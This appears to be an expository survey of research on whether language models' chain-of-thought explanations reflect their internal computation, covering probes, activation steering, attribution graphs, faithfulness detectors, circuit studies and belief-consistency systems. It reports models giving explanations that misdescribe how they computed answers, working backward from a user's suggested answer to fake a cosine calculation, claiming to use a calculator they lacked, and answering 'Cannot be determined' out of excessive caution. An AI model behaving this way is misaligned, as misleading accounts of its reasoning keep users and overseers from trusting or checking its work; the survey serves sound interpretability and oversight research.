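Tests that use only text can show that an answer changed, but not how the model computed it. With access to a model's activations, researchers can look for the answer before the model writes it, alter the computation while it runs, or trace how one part feeds into another. Using these methods, they have found models describing calculations they didn't perform, and have also shown that some explanations are accurate.

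### Three tools and what each can prove

To test whether a model represents "metal" while it reads the question about the suit of armor, we could train a probe to distinguish its activations on texts about metal from those on texts about other materials, then apply the probe to the armor question. If the probe finds "metal", the evidence is correlational, because the model may not use that information. The activations may also contain the fact that museums display armor, which has no bearing on whether it conducts electricity. If the probe doesn't find "metal", a better probe still might.

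An *activation intervention* gives causal evidence. The researcher changes the activations while the model runs and checks whether the output changes. If weakening the representation of "metal" makes the model stop saying that armor conducts, the model was using whatever the researcher weakened, which may include more than the idea of metal. Any large enough change will disrupt a model, so a careful experiment compares the result with that of an equally large change in a random direction.

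An *attribution graph* maps how a model computed one particular output. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from the company Anthropic. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe the method itself in a companion paper. It works like this:

1. Single neurons are hard to interpret because most respond to several unrelated things. The researchers therefore train a substitute for the neurons, made of 30 million *features*. Few features are active at a time, and many respond to something recognizable, such as Texas.
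2. They run a prompt through the substitute. Wherever its activations differ from the real model's, they add an error term to make up the difference. They also copy the real model's *attention patterns*, which determine how much information it takes from each earlier word.
3. They calculate how strongly each active feature promotes or suppresses later features and the output, and remove the weak links.
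4. They label the features by looking at texts that activate them, and group similar ones by hand.
5. They suppress groups of features in the real model and check whether the effects match the graph.

Up to step 4, the graph is only a hypothesis, because it describes the substitute rather than the real model. Step 5 provides the causal evidence, but some effects on other features match the graph automatically because of how the intervention works. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output.

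In one of their examples, the model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento", so it was using the intermediate step. But the graph also contains a direct link from Dallas to Austin, the kind of shortcut that Pan and colleagues describe. An explanation that Dallas is in Texas and Austin is the capital of Texas would therefore have been faithful but not quite complete.

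### Reading the answer before the text reveals it

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) investigated how early two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, settle on an answer. At many points in each chain of thought, they predicted the final answer in three ways. They used a probe on the activations so far, they cut the chain off and forced the model to answer, and they had another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, identify the answer the reasoning had reached in the text so far, or report that it was unclear.

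On MMLU questions, most of which require only recall, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start. The text reader was less accurate at first but later caught up. On GPQA's science questions, which require several steps of reasoning, all three methods started near chance, and for DeepSeek-R1 they improved together.

Boppana and colleagues summarize this with a score that compares how quickly two methods gain accuracy as the chain gets longer. A score near 0 means both methods gained accuracy at about the same rate.

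| Model and questions | Probe against text reader | Forced answer against text reader |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, recall | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, hard science | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, recall | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, hard science | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The contrast is strong for DeepSeek-R1 but much weaker for GPT-OSS, whose score on hard questions is still about half its score on easy ones. The score also does not capture any gap that stays constant, so it is only meaningful alongside the accuracy figures.

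Boppana and colleagues call reasoning "performative" if the model is already confident of its answer but writes as if it were still working it out. When asked what the term "New World Order" meant, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term, then went through all four options three times. The probe had already predicted the final answer with over 90 percent confidence before the model wrote its first word.

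However, the rest of the text can still matter after the probe becomes confident. In another example, about printing part of a list in Python, the probe also reached 90 percent confidence in one option. The model then wrote that the question was about Python 3, and both the text and the probe moved to a different answer. If we had stopped reading at 90 percent, we would have missed the step that decided the answer.

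The successful probes combined activations from the whole text so far. Probes that read a single word's activations did little better than chance on these long chains. Answers were also harder to read early on in smaller models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, and for the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, the probes started near chance. This may be why the probe of the 7-billion-parameter model mentioned earlier found so little a quarter of the way through.

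### What changes of mind track

Reasoning models often write that they should reconsider, or that they have suddenly realized something. To test whether such remarks are just for show, Boppana and colleagues looked at DeepSeek-R1's answers to 522 recall questions. In 215 of these answers, the probe's confidence stayed at or above 90 percent throughout. About 2.0 percent of the steps in those answers contained such remarks, compared with 4.5 percent of the steps in the other answers.

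Changes of mind are about twice as common when the model is less certain. The abstract's claim that they occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe's reading is too strong, because they occurred at almost half the usual rate in answers where confidence never dropped. This suggests that not every change of mind reflected real uncertainty.

The timing is even less clear. On recall questions, but not on the hard ones, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it was reconsidering twice as often in the ten steps after a shift in the probe's reading as at other times. For GPT-OSS, the written reconsideration tended to come before the shift. The results also changed considerably with the choice of window and threshold. A "wait" in the text is therefore weak evidence that the question was difficult for the model, and even weaker evidence that the model changed its mind at that point.

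### Steering the answer and reading the justification

The yes/no probe from *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* predicts the model's answer from its activations just before the reasoning starts. The paper tests the probe on five small models and four tasks. It evaluates the probe by AUC, the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a question the model will answer yes than to one it will answer no. An AUC of 0.5 is chance.

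The paper also reports the effect of replacing the chain of thought with dots or with a similar chain that implied the wrong answer. Each range covers the five models.

| Task | Probe's AUC | Answers changed by dots | Answers changed by a wrong chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this behavior acceptable? | 0.993–0.998 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Does this sentence contain an anachronism? | 0.988–1.000 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
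| Is this sentence about sports plausible? | 0.808–0.961 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Does this follow from the premises? | 0.688–0.878 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

The paper calls these answers "pre-committed", but "first impressions" would be a better name because the commitment can be weak. In the anachronism task, the probe predicted the answer almost perfectly before the reasoning began, yet a wrong chain of reasoning then changed most of the correct answers.

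To test whether the models use this information, the researchers added the probe's direction w to the activations at every word after the prompt:

new activations = old activations + αw.

A positive α pushes the model toward yes and a negative one toward no. In all cases, these pushes flipped more answers than equally large pushes in random directions. The random pushes also flipped answers, often at a rate approaching 50 percent, which is what we'd expect from a model so disrupted that it guesses.

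In some of the justifications that models wrote for their flipped answers, the conclusion followed from a made-up premise, which the paper calls *confabulation*. When asked whether a sentence about Lionel Messi shooting a free throw is plausible, the model correctly answered no without steering. When steered toward yes, it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and concluded that the sentence is plausible. In other justifications, the premises were true but the conclusion didn't follow. One model wrote that limes are the cheapest fruit on the stand, and then that the statement "limes is the cheapest" is implausible.

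Checking whether the answer follows from the explanation would catch the mistake about limes but not the one about Messi, which a reader can catch only by knowing the facts. In a random sample of 200 flipped answers, a language model acting as judge found both a false premise and a bad inference in 108, only a false premise in 47, and only a bad inference in 40. The share with both faults rose with the strength of the push, so some of these cases probably reflect damage from the push rather than an attempt to justify an answer. When the judge classified the sample again, it gave the same label 81.5 percent of the time.

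The experiment shows that the direction influences the answer, but not that the answer was fixed before the reasoning began. Because the researchers kept pushing until the end, they may simply have pushed the model toward "yes" as it wrote its answer. This would explain the limes example. In the Messi example, the push may have produced the false premise, which may then have produced the answer. If so, that answer did depend on the written reasoning.

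The method also did not work on GPT-OSS-20B, the one reasoning model tested. The probe was considerably less accurate for this model on every task except the anachronism task, and steering had a negligible effect even on that task. The paper suggests that reasoning models work out more of the answer in the text they write, which fits the results for DeepSeek-R1 on hard questions.

### How a model adds 36 and 59

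A probe can find an answer early, but it doesn't show how the model reached it. Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs to study that process, and their best-known example is the sum 36 + 59.

The graph contains two parallel paths. One works with rough sizes, combining features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 into a feature for a sum near 92. The other works only with final digits. A feature that responds to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 activates a feature for a sum ending in 5. Together, "near 92" and "ends in 5" give 95.

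To work out what these features respond to, the researchers gave the model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted which sums activated each feature. A feature for final digits, for example, appears as a regular grid of points.

They then asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens, which is how schools teach addition. The explanation is supporting because the answer follows from it, but it doesn't accurately describe what the model did. The graph contains the step that combines 6 and 9, but no carrying and no separate addition of the tens.

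Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training. The model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but it learned to add through a separate process that nobody wrote down, so its explanations need not match how it adds.

The model in this example had been told to answer in one word and explained its answer only when asked afterward, so the explanation was post-hoc, although people sometimes cite the example as evidence against chain of thought. If the model had written "6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1" before answering, those words would have been part of its input, and it might have used them to reach the answer.

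Post-hoc explanations can also be accurate. In another of the paper's examples, a woman who is 30 weeks pregnant has high blood pressure, a headache and pain in her upper abdomen. When asked which other symptom to check for, the model suggested visual disturbances, then explained that the case looked like preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The prompt doesn't mention preeclampsia, but features for it were active before the model answered. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model instead suggested asking about decreased appetite, a symptom of gallbladder problems, which were another candidate diagnosis. So the main reason the model gave did influence its answer, although the graph shows that the pregnancy and blood pressure mattered far more than the other symptoms.

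### Working back from a supplied answer

Lindsey and colleagues also found a misleading chain of thought. The model had to calculate the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5, which it can't do reliably in its head. The user claimed to have worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was about 0.8 and that multiplying by 5 gives 4. (The cosine is really about 0.755, if the number is in radians.)

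In the graph, the 0.8 comes from the user's suggested answer, 4. The model divided 4 by the 5 it was about to multiply by, and wrote down the result as if it had calculated a cosine. Suppressing the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5" moved the model away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the model consistently produced a chain that ended in the new answer.

They compared this with a problem that required the square root of 0.64. Here the graph shows that the model did take the square root of 64, as it wrote, and that it reached the right answer whatever the user suggested. The two chains look equally sensible to a reader.

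In the cosine case, the final answer was the product of the written 0.8 and 5. If a researcher had changed the 0.8 in the text, the answer would probably have changed, so a test of dependence would have counted the chain as faithful. A hint test would have shown that the chain doesn't mention the user's answer, but only the graph shows how the model used that answer to produce the 0.8.

In a third version, with no suggested answer, the model wrote that it had used a calculator, which it didn't have. The graph showed no sign of a real calculation. This is weaker evidence than the division by 5, because the graph may have left out something the model did.

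The graph for the cosine also doesn't show why the model used the user's answer, because that depends on attention patterns, which the method copies but doesn't explain. The researchers also designed these problems with a good idea of what they would find. It would be much harder to discover the same thing in an ordinary conversation without already suspecting it.

### Detecting unfaithful chains from activations

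Building a graph by hand for every answer isn't practical, so some researchers are trying to train automatic detectors. In October 2026, Wang, He and colleagues presented one called VERITAS in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*. It tracks how the meaning of the activations changes from layer to layer and from the start of a chain of thought to its end.

VERITAS puts activations into words using the Jacobian lens. This method estimates which words an activation in the middle of the network makes the model more likely to write later. Wang and colleagues compared faithful and unfaithful chains written for the same question, and found the words that best separated the two at each layer and in each fifth of the chain. Activations in faithful chains leaned more toward words like "text", "provided" and "assess". A simple classifier then uses which of these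 words appear, where in the network they appear, and how steadily the pattern changes.

They tested VERITAS with two small models on five sets of chains. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the detector's accuracy on faithful chains and its accuracy on unfaithful ones, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Chains | Qwen3 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with a misleading hint (BonaFide) | 0.852 | 0.884 |
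| Algebra | 0.765 | 0.720 |
| Logic | 0.719 | 0.688 |
| Common misconceptions | 0.768 | 0.773 |
| Biomedicine | 0.641 | 0.621 |
| Average | 0.749 | 0.737 |

The best competing method averaged 0.655 for Qwen3 and 0.644 for Llama. The detector is clearly better, but not accurate enough for anyone to rely on a single verdict. Of the 1,016 BonaFide chains, 87.5 percent are unfaithful. If the detector were 85 percent accurate on both faithful and unfaithful chains, more than half of the chains it passed as faithful would be unfaithful.

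A bigger concern is where the labels came from. In BonaFide, every chain follows a misleading hint and counts as faithful if it acknowledges relying on that hint, so these labels have the same limits as other hint tests. For the other four sets, experts read the chains and judged whether they were faithful. The experts agreed well with each other, but, as Jacovi and Goldberg object, people can't tell from the text alone how a model reached its answer. A detector trained on the experts' labels therefore learns to predict their judgments.

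VERITAS also usually examines the wrong model. Several other models wrote most of the chains, and Wang and colleagues fed the finished text to Qwen3 or Llama and recorded the activations. Those activations can't show how the model that wrote a chain reached its answer, so VERITAS may have learned to recognize a style of writing that tends to go with unfaithful reasoning. That could still be useful, but it doesn't support the paper's claim to explain how unfaithful reasoning develops inside a model.

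The detector worked fairly well on new material. When Wang and colleagues trained it on one of the four expert-labeled sets and tested it on another, it kept 88 to 90 percent of its balanced accuracy. Guessing would keep about 69 percent, so those figures make the result look better than it is.

### Does a graph for one prompt apply to the next?

An attribution graph explains one output for one prompt, so it is a local explanation in the same sense as the sentence about armor. Its error terms and attention patterns are specific to that prompt. The graph leaves out whatever the error terms contain, and people have to label and group the features before anyone can read it. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they say that even these successes capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

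Some of the parts are also active in other contexts. The feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 was active in a table of astronomical measurements, where the model had to predict when an observation would end, and in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal was founded, gives the volume's year of publication, 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

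But finding the same feature in two places doesn't mean the whole computation is the same. To test this, researchers look for a *circuit*, a small set of a model's components and connections that can reproduce its behavior on a task. They usually find it by averaging over many prompts, which assumes the model handles them all the same way. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested that assumption in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*.

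They measured how well a circuit C works when everything outside it is disabled:

score = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅)).

Here m is how strongly the model prefers the right answer to a wrong one, G is the full model, and ∅ is the model with the circuit disabled as well as the rest. A score of 1 means the circuit does as well as the full model. Rai and colleagues call this score "faithfulness", which is yet another use of the word. The score compares part of the model with the whole and involves no written explanation.

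The researchers first mixed addition problems with an unrelated task, remembering which object is in which box. The circuit for addition scored 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on the boxes, so the model evidently handles the two tasks differently. Yet a circuit derived from the mixture scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes, because it combined parts used for each task. A high score therefore doesn't show that a circuit represents a single way of solving a problem.

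Next, they made variants of individual tasks by changing the wording, difficulty or subject matter. In three models, they found a circuit for each variant and tested it on the others. They counted a circuit as failing to transfer if it did worse on another variant than that variant's own circuit, by more than chance would explain.

| Task | Transferred both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
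| Who received the object? | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| What is in the box? | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All pairs | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The loss could be large. In one model, the circuit for recalling the first object in a list scored 0.93 on that variant but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth object. However, about three-quarters of the pairs come from the task with the boxes, so the totals are weak evidence about tasks in general. One-way transfer is also ambiguous, because one variant's circuit may contain everything the other needs and more. The seven pairs that failed in both directions are the strongest evidence for different mechanisms. None of these involved addition, but Rai and colleagues tested only five pairs of addition variants, all on one model.

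*Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) finds more in common between prompts that give examples of a task, such as naming capitals, and prompts that describe the task in words. It examines attention heads, the components that move information between words. On average, 73 percent of the heads it identified for a task were the same for both kinds of prompt.

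*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) examines what such components pass to each other. Its prompts were unfinished sentences in four languages in which one of two named people gives something away, and the model had to name the recipient. Prompts with the same sentence structure had similar circuits across languages, but within each structure the circuits also differed by language. Models can therefore use the same components for different prompts while sending different information through them. Unlike attribution graphs, the paper's method traces why the model attends to particular words, and it doesn't need a substitute model, but it still produces one circuit per prompt.

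A circuit can also fail to be specific to its task. Across the six tasks and five models in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), circuits made of large components were consistent within a task. But disabling another task's circuit hurt accuracy about as much as disabling the task's own. Circuits made of single neurons were more specific to their task but much less consistent within it.

This is compatible with Rai and colleagues' finding that their circuits worked badly on other tasks. One experiment disables a circuit to test whether the model needs it, while the other disables everything else to test whether the circuit is enough on its own. A component that the model uses for almost every task will be needed for those tasks without being enough for any of them.

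### Taking the weights apart

All of these methods start from particular prompts. A model's parameters, or *weights*, stay the same for every prompt, so a description of the weights could in principle cover all of the model's behavior. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) try to provide such a description by splitting the weights into simple parts. They hope that using these parts to explain how the model handles single inputs will add up to an explanation of the whole model.

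The weights of a model form large tables of numbers, called matrices. The method writes each matrix W approximately as a sum of very simple matrices:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_C v_Cᵀ.

In each term, the vector v determines what the part responds to, and u determines what it adds to the result. There are many ways to write a matrix like this, so the method looks for parts of which the model needs only a few on any one input. It also requires that removing the others, completely or partly and in any combination, leave the output nearly unchanged.

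The words "in any combination" matter because two parts can cancel each other out. Suppose one part pushes the model toward saying that armor conducts, and another pushes equally hard against it. Removing both changes nothing, so we might conclude that neither matters, but removing only one shows that they do. There are far too many combinations to try them all. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) tested an earlier version of the method, which tries random combinations, on toy models and slightly larger ones. The 2026 version searches for the combinations that do the most damage.

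Bushnaq and colleagues applied the new version to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. Many of the parts had recognizable roles, such as helping to choose between "his" and "her" or to close a bracket. The researchers also edited some of them by hand to change how the model predicts emotions, and the edits worked as intended, which is good evidence that they had understood those parts. But the model is tiny by current standards, and nobody yet knows whether the method works on a model that can write a useful explanation.

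Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) argue in *Weights Read and Write Features* that existing methods of this kind are hard to scale. Their alternative ties each part of a matrix to a feature in the activations and trains it to reproduce that matrix's output rather than the model's final output. They tried it on models with up to 8 billion parameters.

To test whether the parts were interpretable, Cao and colleagues gave a language model four texts that activated one part and a fifth that activated a different one, and asked it to find the odd one out. When the parts came from Gemma-2-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters, it succeeded 62 percent of the time with the new method and 20 percent of the time, the same as guessing, with the method of Bushnaq and colleagues. However, Cao and colleagues took apart only one matrix in each model for this comparison, while Bushnaq and colleagues' results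 cover the whole of a very small model.

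## Does the model hold the beliefs its explanation states?

Nobody can yet read a large model's beliefs from its weights. A much easier way to check whether a model believes a premise, such as "a suit of armor is made of metal", is to ask the model whether the premise is true. Entailer does this with each premise it generates. This check relies on the simple definition of belief, which counts a yes answer as belief. But some models answer yes to almost anything, and others answer yes to a statement and then contradict it.

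### What a yes is worth

Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021), in *BeliefBank*, asked Macaw, the system whose explanations raters later compared with Entailer's, whether thousands of simple statements about animals and plants were true. Macaw answered yes to about 98 percent of the true statements, but only about 54 percent of the statements it answered yes to were true. For example, it answered yes when asked whether a poodle is a bathroom. If such a model answers yes to "metals conduct electricity", we learn little, because it might also answer yes to "wood conducts electricity".

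The answer can also depend on the wording. In a transcript reproduced by Kassner and colleagues, a system agreed that oxygen is colorless, but when asked what color oxygen is, it answered blue. It then said that plants produce oxygen, and that the gas plants produce is green. Under the simple definition, this system believes that oxygen is colorless, but few people would say that it holds this belief.

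The richer definitions, which also cover paraphrases and implications, would rule that out. On the stricter *dispositional* view, which comes from philosophy, believing something means acting as if it were true across many situations. Someone who agrees that a wire is live and then casually picks it up with bare hands probably doesn't believe it. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) observes that nearly every theory of belief involves some combination of internal representations and dispositions to act. Saying yes is one act in one situation, so it is weak evidence of a disposition.

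Direct questions can also understate what a model knows. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) measures grammatical knowledge both from the probabilities a model assigns and from its answers to explicit questions about grammar. In the languages with the most training text, a Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters was 47 percentage points more accurate when measured by its probabilities than by its answers. For the 27-billion-parameter version, the gap was 7 points.

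### Repairing beliefs with hand-written rules

A program can look for contradictions among a model's answers and change some of the answers. Kassner and colleagues gave their system 2,612 rules, such as "if X is a dog, X has a tail" and "if X is a bird, X is not a fish". Each rule had a weight, and each of Macaw's answers had a weight based on the model's confidence. A *MaxSAT solver*, a program that finds the true/false labels with the lowest total weight of violations, then determined which answers to change.

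Macaw had said, for instance, that a pine is both a plant and a vertebrate. Rejecting "plant" would have conflicted with other answers, such as that a pine is a tree, so the solver rejected "vertebrate" instead. The solver raised consistency to about 95 percent and F1, an accuracy score that penalizes both missed truths and accepted falsehoods, from 69 to 86. But it also changed some correct answers to wrong ones. Macaw had denied that a rat is a cat, but rats have tails and catch mice, and enough weak clues like these led the solver to conclude that a rat is a cat.

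Kassner and colleagues also tried adding Macaw's earlier answers to its prompt. Macaw answered that swallows have gills, but gave the opposite answer when the prompt included its earlier statement that swallows are not fish. So whether it "believed" that swallows have gills depended on what else was in the prompt.

### REFLEX, step by step

People had to supply the rules for BeliefBank. In REFLEX, which Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models with Rationality*, describe, the model writes its own. Their example question asks which animal gives live birth, a giraffe or a spider. The system works as follows:

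1. Like Entailer, it turns each option into a statement, such as "giraffes give live birth", and has the model write premises for it, then premises for those premises, down to a fixed depth. Each set of premises and its conclusion form a rule.
2. The system adds the negation of every statement, with premises of its own, and a rule that exactly one of the pair should be true. It also requires at least one answer to be true and adds a penalty if more than one is.
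3. The model says whether each statement is true and whether each set of premises implies its conclusion. The system records its confidence in both.
4. A MaxSAT solver searches for the cheapest way to make the labels fit together. Changing a label costs the model's confidence in that label, and breaking a rule costs the confidence in that rule.
5. The system deletes any rules that are still broken and takes its answer from what remains.

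The solver therefore minimizes

total cost = sum of confidences in changed labels + sum of weights of broken rules.

In this example, the model says that both animals give live birth and is more confident about the spider. It also says that spiders do *not* give live birth. Kassner and colleagues don't give confidences, so these are made up:

| Statement | Model's label | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
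| Giraffes give live birth | true | 0.80 |
| Spiders give live birth | true | 0.90 |
| Spiders do not give live birth | true | 0.70 |
| Mammals give live birth | true | 0.95 |
| A giraffe is a mammal | true | 0.98 |

Suppose the model is also 0.95 confident that the last two statements imply the first, and that it costs 1 to accept both a statement and its negation, and 1 to accept both answers. (The graph in the paper also contains an argument that spiders are rodents and rodents give live birth. Assume here that the model rejects its first premise, and leave out the other negations.) The solver could then do any of the following:

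| Change | Cost |
|---|---|
| Leave everything as it is | 1 + 1 = 2.00 |
| Reject "spiders give live birth" | 0.90 |
| Reject "spiders do not give live birth" | 0.70 + 1 = 1.70 |
| Reject that and "giraffes give live birth" | 0.70 + 0.80 + 0.95 = 2.45 |

The repair with the lowest penalty is to reject "spiders give live birth", even though the model was more confident in it than in the statement about giraffes. The system made this choice because of the other statements in the graph. If the graph had contained only the two answers, the penalty would have been 0.80 for rejecting the giraffe statement and 0.90 for rejecting the spider statement, so the system would have kept the spider statement.

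The real graphs are much larger, averaging over 350 nodes per question, most of them statements. Kassner and colleagues used Entailer's 11-billion-parameter model and measured *consistency*, which is how often the system accepts a rule's conclusion when it accepts the rule's premises.

| Questions | Consistency, model alone | Consistency, REFLEX | Accuracy, model alone | Accuracy, REFLEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
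| EntailmentBank | 87.0% | 96.1% | 79.4% | 79.9% |
| OpenBookQA | 88.2% | 95.9% | 74.0% | 75.0% |
| QuaRTz | 85.7% | 96.6% | 80.2% | 80.0% |

The gain of 8 to 11 points in consistency is expected, since the solver is designed to break as few rules as possible. The unchanged accuracy is more informative. BeliefBank's solver made answers much more accurate, probably because people had written the rules and most of them were true. In REFLEX, the same model generates both the rules and the answers, and making them agree did not make the answers more accurate.

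Much of the repair involved direct contradictions. When Kassner and colleagues left out the rules linking each statement to its negation, consistency on a development set fell from 96.1 to 90.4 percent. Leaving out the rules linking premises to conclusions lowered it only to 93.8 percent.

About 30 percent of the 50 REFLEX errors examined occurred because the model hadn't written a rule that the correct answer needed. For example, the system concluded that people can't survive the loss of a lung, because nothing in the graph mentioned that they have two. In another 30 percent, the solver left a false belief in place because the model was too confident in it or there was too little evidence against it. Bad rules caused about 10 percent. In one case, the model reasoned that because some people don't mind not moving for an hour and breathing is a kind of movement, some people don't mind not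 breathing for an hour.

### Who holds the repaired beliefs?

The solver changes labels in the graph but doesn't change the model, so the model will still answer yes if asked again whether spiders give live birth. The repaired beliefs belong to the combination of model and solver. Kassner and colleagues say that the graph accurately explains how the overall system reached its answer, but they make no claim about how the model reasons internally.

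*Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) similarly argues that a simple question-answering system built on a language model does not, properly speaking, have beliefs, but that the idea of having beliefs at least makes sense for a larger system containing the model. REFLEX, a modest example of such a system, revises its answers when they conflict, which the model alone doesn't do.

The repair makes the graph less useful for finding out what the *model* believes, though, because the repaired graph contains labels that the model would reject. The original graph is a better record because it shows where the model's answers conflict. In another example, the model agreed that heating ice melts it, that melting leaves a puddle, and that these two facts imply that heating ice leaves a puddle, but it denied that heating ice leaves a puddle. An explanation made of the two premises would have used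 statements the model accepts to support a conclusion it rejects.

REFLEX also builds each graph from a single question, and the graph covers only what the model wrote to support the possible answers. REFLEX doesn't keep the graph for the next question, so it could accept "rodents give live birth" in one graph and reject it in another. As future work, Kassner and colleagues suggest keeping one graph across questions and feeding the repairs back into the model.

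### Do current models contradict themselves?

Macaw and Entailer's model are old and small by today's standards. When Kassner and colleagues built their systems, they could already cite several studies of inconsistent answers, including a 2021 study of paraphrases by Elazar and colleagues. Current models rarely claim that a poodle is a bathroom, but they still contradict themselves.

Gu and Chen (2026) wrote 350 questions and four variants of each for *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*. Some variants change only the style, such as by using the passive voice. Others change the logical form. A question about whether cats are mammals becomes "Is it NOT the case that it is NOT true that cats are mammals?" The *contrapositive* replaces "if it is raining, the ground is wet" with "if the ground is not wet, it is not raining". Gu and Chen count a model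 as consistent on a question only if it gets all five versions right. For the two kinds of variant in the last columns, the model had to get both the original and the variant right.

| Model | Original question right | All five right | Double negation | Passive voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9% | 60.3% | 84.6% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9% | 86.6% | 93.1% | 98.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1% | 86.9% | 93.1% | 94.0% |
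| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9% | 89.4% | 96.0% | 94.3% |
| o4-mini | 98.6% | 96.9% | 98.0% | 99.7% |

Part of the gap between the first two columns is arithmetic, because a model that gets each version right 97 percent of the time, independently, will get all five right only 86 percent of the time. The measure also counts a model as inconsistent if it is wrong in the same way all five times, although its beliefs would be stable.

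Rewording a question in the passive voice caused few problems, while negations and contrapositives caused more, especially for GPT-5.4-mini. A model that fails on a double negative about cats has probably lost track of the negatives, so the failure doesn't show that it doubts cats are mammals. Many people would also find that question hard to follow. These results are therefore weak evidence that the models hold contradictory beliefs about the world, and better evidence that a model's "yes" to a complicated sentence is unreliable.

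Asking GPT-5.4 to think step by step left its overall score at 86.6 percent. Turning on its built-in reasoning also left the score unchanged, but only because two large changes canceled out. Consistency rose from 50 to 94 percent on questions with nested negations, but fell from 92 to 20 percent on questions about "all" and "some". It fell because the model answered "Cannot be determined" 119 times out of 250, and Gu and Chen marked all of these answers wrong. They attribute this to excessive caution. If some of these questions go from "all A are B" to "some A are B", the caution may be justified, because in modern logic that inference fails when there are no As. They ran the tests in April 2026, so newer models may do better.

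In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) put an irrelevant sentence before a question without changing the question itself. For instance, they add a remark about tourists visiting a castle before a subtraction problem about visitors to Buckingham Palace. They ask the model 30 times with such sentences and 30 times without, and score how similar the two sets of answers are. If the model has a settled view, the added sentences should not affect its answers.

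They then tested whether stable answers are more often correct, using AUC, the probability that a correct answer has a higher stability score than a wrong one (0.5 is chance). Across 16 models, the AUC was 0.92 on simple arithmetic problems and 0.82 on short factual questions, but only 0.60 on high school statistics. Stability predicted correctness better than checking answers across paraphrases did on all six sets of questions. The models' stated confidence predicted correctness about as well as chance, with an AUC between 0.49 and 0.54.

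Stability is only one part of belief, and a stable answer can be wrong. On the statistics questions, stable answers were hardly more likely to be right than unstable ones. But asking the same question in different contexts is clearly a better way to find out whether a model has a settled view than asking it once.

### Defining a concept and applying it

A model may affirm a general statement however it is worded and still not use it. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) looked for this in seven models from 2024 and early 2025. In their opening example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. It then completed a poem in that scheme with a word that didn't rhyme, but recognized this when asked.

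Mancoridis and colleagues start from how we test people. An exam can't cover every use of a concept, but a few good questions are enough because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. They call a set of questions a *keystone* if any person who answers all of them correctly must have understood the concept. If a model answers the keystone correctly but gets other uses of the concept wrong, they call its understanding "potemkin", after the fake villages.

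They used a definition as the keystone for each of 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as the haiku, the zero-sum game and the sunk cost fallacy. The models had to define each concept, classify examples as fitting it or not, write an example that met certain constraints, and edit an example so that it did or didn't fit. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 percent of the time.

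This table shows how often models failed to apply concepts they had correctly defined. The last column comes from a separate test, in which a model wrote an example or a counterexample of a concept and later judged whether it was an example. It shows how often the judgment contradicted what the model was meant to write.

| Model | Errors in classifying | Errors in writing | Errors in editing | Contradicted its own example |
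|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25% | 23% | 29% | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 38% | 35% | 32% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29% | 38% | 36% | 7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24% | 39% | 52% | 2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27% | 41% | 43% | 5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 29% | 43% | 36% | 10% |
| Qwen2-VL | 33% | 62% | 52% | 7% |

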